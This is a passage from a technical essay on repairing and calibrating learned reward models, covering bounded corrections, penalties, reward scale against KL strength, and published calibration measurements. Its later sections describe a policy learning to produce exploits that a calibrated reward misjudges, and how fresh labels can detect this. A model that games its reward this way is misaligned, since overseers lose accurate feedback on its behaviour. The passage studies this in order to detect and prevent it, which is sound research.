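To assign 95% probability to the correct preference, the correction needs a bound of about 1.5 if the proxy is neutral and about 3 if the proxy favors the wrong option by 3. In the second case, with a bound of only 1, that probability can't exceed 27%, so the corrected reward still ranks the pair wrongly.

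The designer has to set the multiplier k before the bound, because k scales the proxy's error. If the proxy is wrong by 0.3 in its own units and k is 11, it is wrong by 3.3 in log-odds, and a bound that looked large enough before scaling is too small.

A bound can also prevent the correction from reducing overconfidence. Suppose the proxy scores the right response 6 higher than the wrong one, which predicts that people will choose it 99.8% of the time, but they choose it only 80% of the time. The margin should be 1.4, so the correction has to reduce it by 4.6. This requires a bound of at least 2.3, because the correction can lower one response's reward and raise the other's, each by at most the bound.

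On the other hand, a tight bound is useful when there are few labels. If everyone so far has chosen the same response, training with ordinary cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin, pushing the predicted probability of that choice towards 100%. Where the proxy scores both responses equally, a bound of 1 caps this probability at 88%, which may be closer to the share of the next hundred people who would choose that response.

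When rewards are summed over a segment, the bound has little effect because small corrections add up over 50 steps. To predict a preference with 95% confidence, the correction needs to be only 0.03 per step in each segment if the proxy scores the segments equally, and 0.06 if it scores the wrong segment higher by a total of 3. A bound of 1 rules out this prediction only when the proxy scores the wrong segment higher by an average of nearly 2 or more per step. So the tanh that Cao and colleagues use on robot tasks gives almost no protection against overconfidence, while the same tanh on a language model's single score could keep predictions much too close to 50%.

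### A penalty that preserves overconfidence

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a loss that penalises any correction to a pair that the proxy already ranks as the person did. This protects rewards that are probably right, but a correct ranking doesn't mean the margin is the right size.

Suppose the proxy favours A over B by 6, but only eight of ten people choose A. Cross-entropy alone would reduce the margin to 1.4, which predicts that 80% of people choose A. The penalties limit this correction. For the eight answers that agree with the proxy, they apply to the squared corrections to both behaviours. For the two that disagree, they apply only to the squared correction to B, which those people preferred. If each penalty is an average over its pairs with a weight of 1, the best correction reduces the margin only to 4.6, which still predicts that 99% choose A.

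The penalty also keeps a proxy underconfident if its margins are too small. If the proxy's margin is 0.2 and people agree with it 90% of the time, most answers count as correctly ranked, so the loss discourages the larger margin needed to match that rate of agreement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken the penalties as agreeing pairs accumulate, so enough labels would eventually remove the distortion. They also aimed for a good policy rather than good probabilities, and leaving a correct ranking alone is reasonable for that purpose. Fitting the multiplier first would get most of the benefit of both, because it adjusts the general level of confidence without using the correction. It wouldn't help if the proxy is overconfident about only some kinds of behaviour.

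### Why scale matters in training

Multiplying every reward by a constant stops being harmless when training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The objective then has the form J(π) − βF(π), where J is the expected return, F measures how far the policy π departs from the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the reward by k gives

$$k\,J(\pi) - \beta F(\pi) = k\left(J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{k}F(\pi)\right)$$

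The factor k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by k is equivalent to dividing the penalty's strength by k. In the lockdown problem, the penalised methods of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a strength of 0.06. If the designer multiplied the reward by 11 and kept that strength, the effect would be the same as using a strength of about 0.0055 with the original reward.

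For language models, the usual penalty is the KL divergence, and the best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(margin/β). Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, people prefer one of them 90% of the time, and the reward is calibrated, so the margin is 2.2. With β = 1, the trained model produces the preferred response 90% of the time. If the reward is overconfident and doubles the margin to 4.4, the trained model produces it 99% of the time.

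A developer can undo an error in the reward's overall scale by tuning β based on the results. But no single β works if the reward is calibrated on ordinary responses and overconfident about exploits, because the penalty is effectively weakest for the exploits. The scale can also change between rounds as the correction grows, so a penalty tuned on the uncorrected proxy may be too weak later.

How much the reward's scale matters depends on the training algorithm. Soft actor-critic, which Cao and colleagues use, adds a bonus for random behaviour, so larger rewards make the agent less random unless the algorithm adjusts the bonus. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier on the reward before the penalty is applied, so overconfidence in the overall scale does no harm there.

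### How well calibrated existing reward models are

The available calibration measurements cover reward models learned from scratch, mostly for language models. In 2023, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* reported an accuracy of 72.3% and an expected calibration error of 14.5% on prompts and responses like those in training. If all of the calibration error came from overconfidence, the model's average confidence in its choices was about 87%.

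*RewardUQ*, a more recent paper, reports better calibration. It trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, whose prompts and responses come from other sources. The ECE stayed below 10% across several methods and two model sizes, 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models were slightly overconfident at fairly high confidence levels, and the paper attributes the larger models' diminishing gains on its combined score to greater overconfidence.

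Ordinary reward models are probably less well calibrated than these figures suggest. When choosing training settings, *RewardUQ* first set an ECE limit of 5% on held-out UltraFeedback data, whereas most developers select for accuracy alone. The smaller models' predictions also cluster around 50%, where a model can have a low ECE without being informative. Calibration may be worse on RewardBench than on UltraFeedback, but a limit of 5% on UltraFeedback and a result below 10% on RewardBench don't prove it.

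Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on control tasks, using standard datasets of simulated robot behaviour. Their method tracks the uncertainty in a neural network's weights as each new answer arrives. Its calibration matched or beat that of four other Bayesian methods, but the policies trained on its rewards were only competitive with those trained on the other methods' rewards. Better calibration may therefore help more with choosing comparisons than with improving the final policy.

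Some results that sound relevant don't measure whether a reward gives the right preference probabilities. *InfAlign* (2024) calls reward models "miscalibrated" because their scores don't match a response's rank among 100 responses from the reference model. A reward could match those ranks exactly and still give the wrong probabilities. If one response ranks above 90% of the others and a second above 50%, the margin is 0.4, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first a 60% chance of being preferred, whatever people actually prefer. The "overconfidence" that Fein and colleagues found in five reward models means favouring confidently worded answers over hedged ones.

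### Calibration after the policy changes

A reward that is calibrated before training can be badly wrong afterwards, even if the reward hasn't changed. Suppose the reward predicts that people will choose each response in a group over a typical reference response 86% of the time. Nine in ten of these responses are honest, and people choose those 95% of the time. The rest are exploits, which people choose 5% of the time. Across the group, people choose the response 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of the time, so the reward is perfectly calibrated on this group. If the exploits are easier to produce, training may teach the model to produce nothing else. The reward would then still predict 86%, but people would choose the model's responses only 5% of the time.

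This example is a calculation, and direct measurements of the effect are hard to find. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates alone. The insulin reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues led to worse policies after longer training, which is consistent with this problem, but they measured returns rather than probabilities.

Disagreement within an ensemble might give a warning, but it is less reliable for corrections than for rewards learned from scratch, because all the corrections share the same proxy. If no preference comparison includes a new exploit and the corrections there are all near zero, the ensemble members agree with the proxy and so with each other, and the ensemble's uncertainty looks low. The designer should also compare the members' margins rather than their raw rewards, because arbitrary constants in the rewards can inflate the apparent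 uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* notes.

Fresh labels are a safer check, and reward repair already collects them in every round. The designer can use them to test the previous round's reward before fitting the correction to them. If the reward's ECE jumps from 3% to 30%, the policy has probably found behaviour that the reward scores wrongly. Each trajectory appears in many of the comparisons, so the designer should estimate the uncertainty in the ECE by resampling whole trajectories rather than individual labels.
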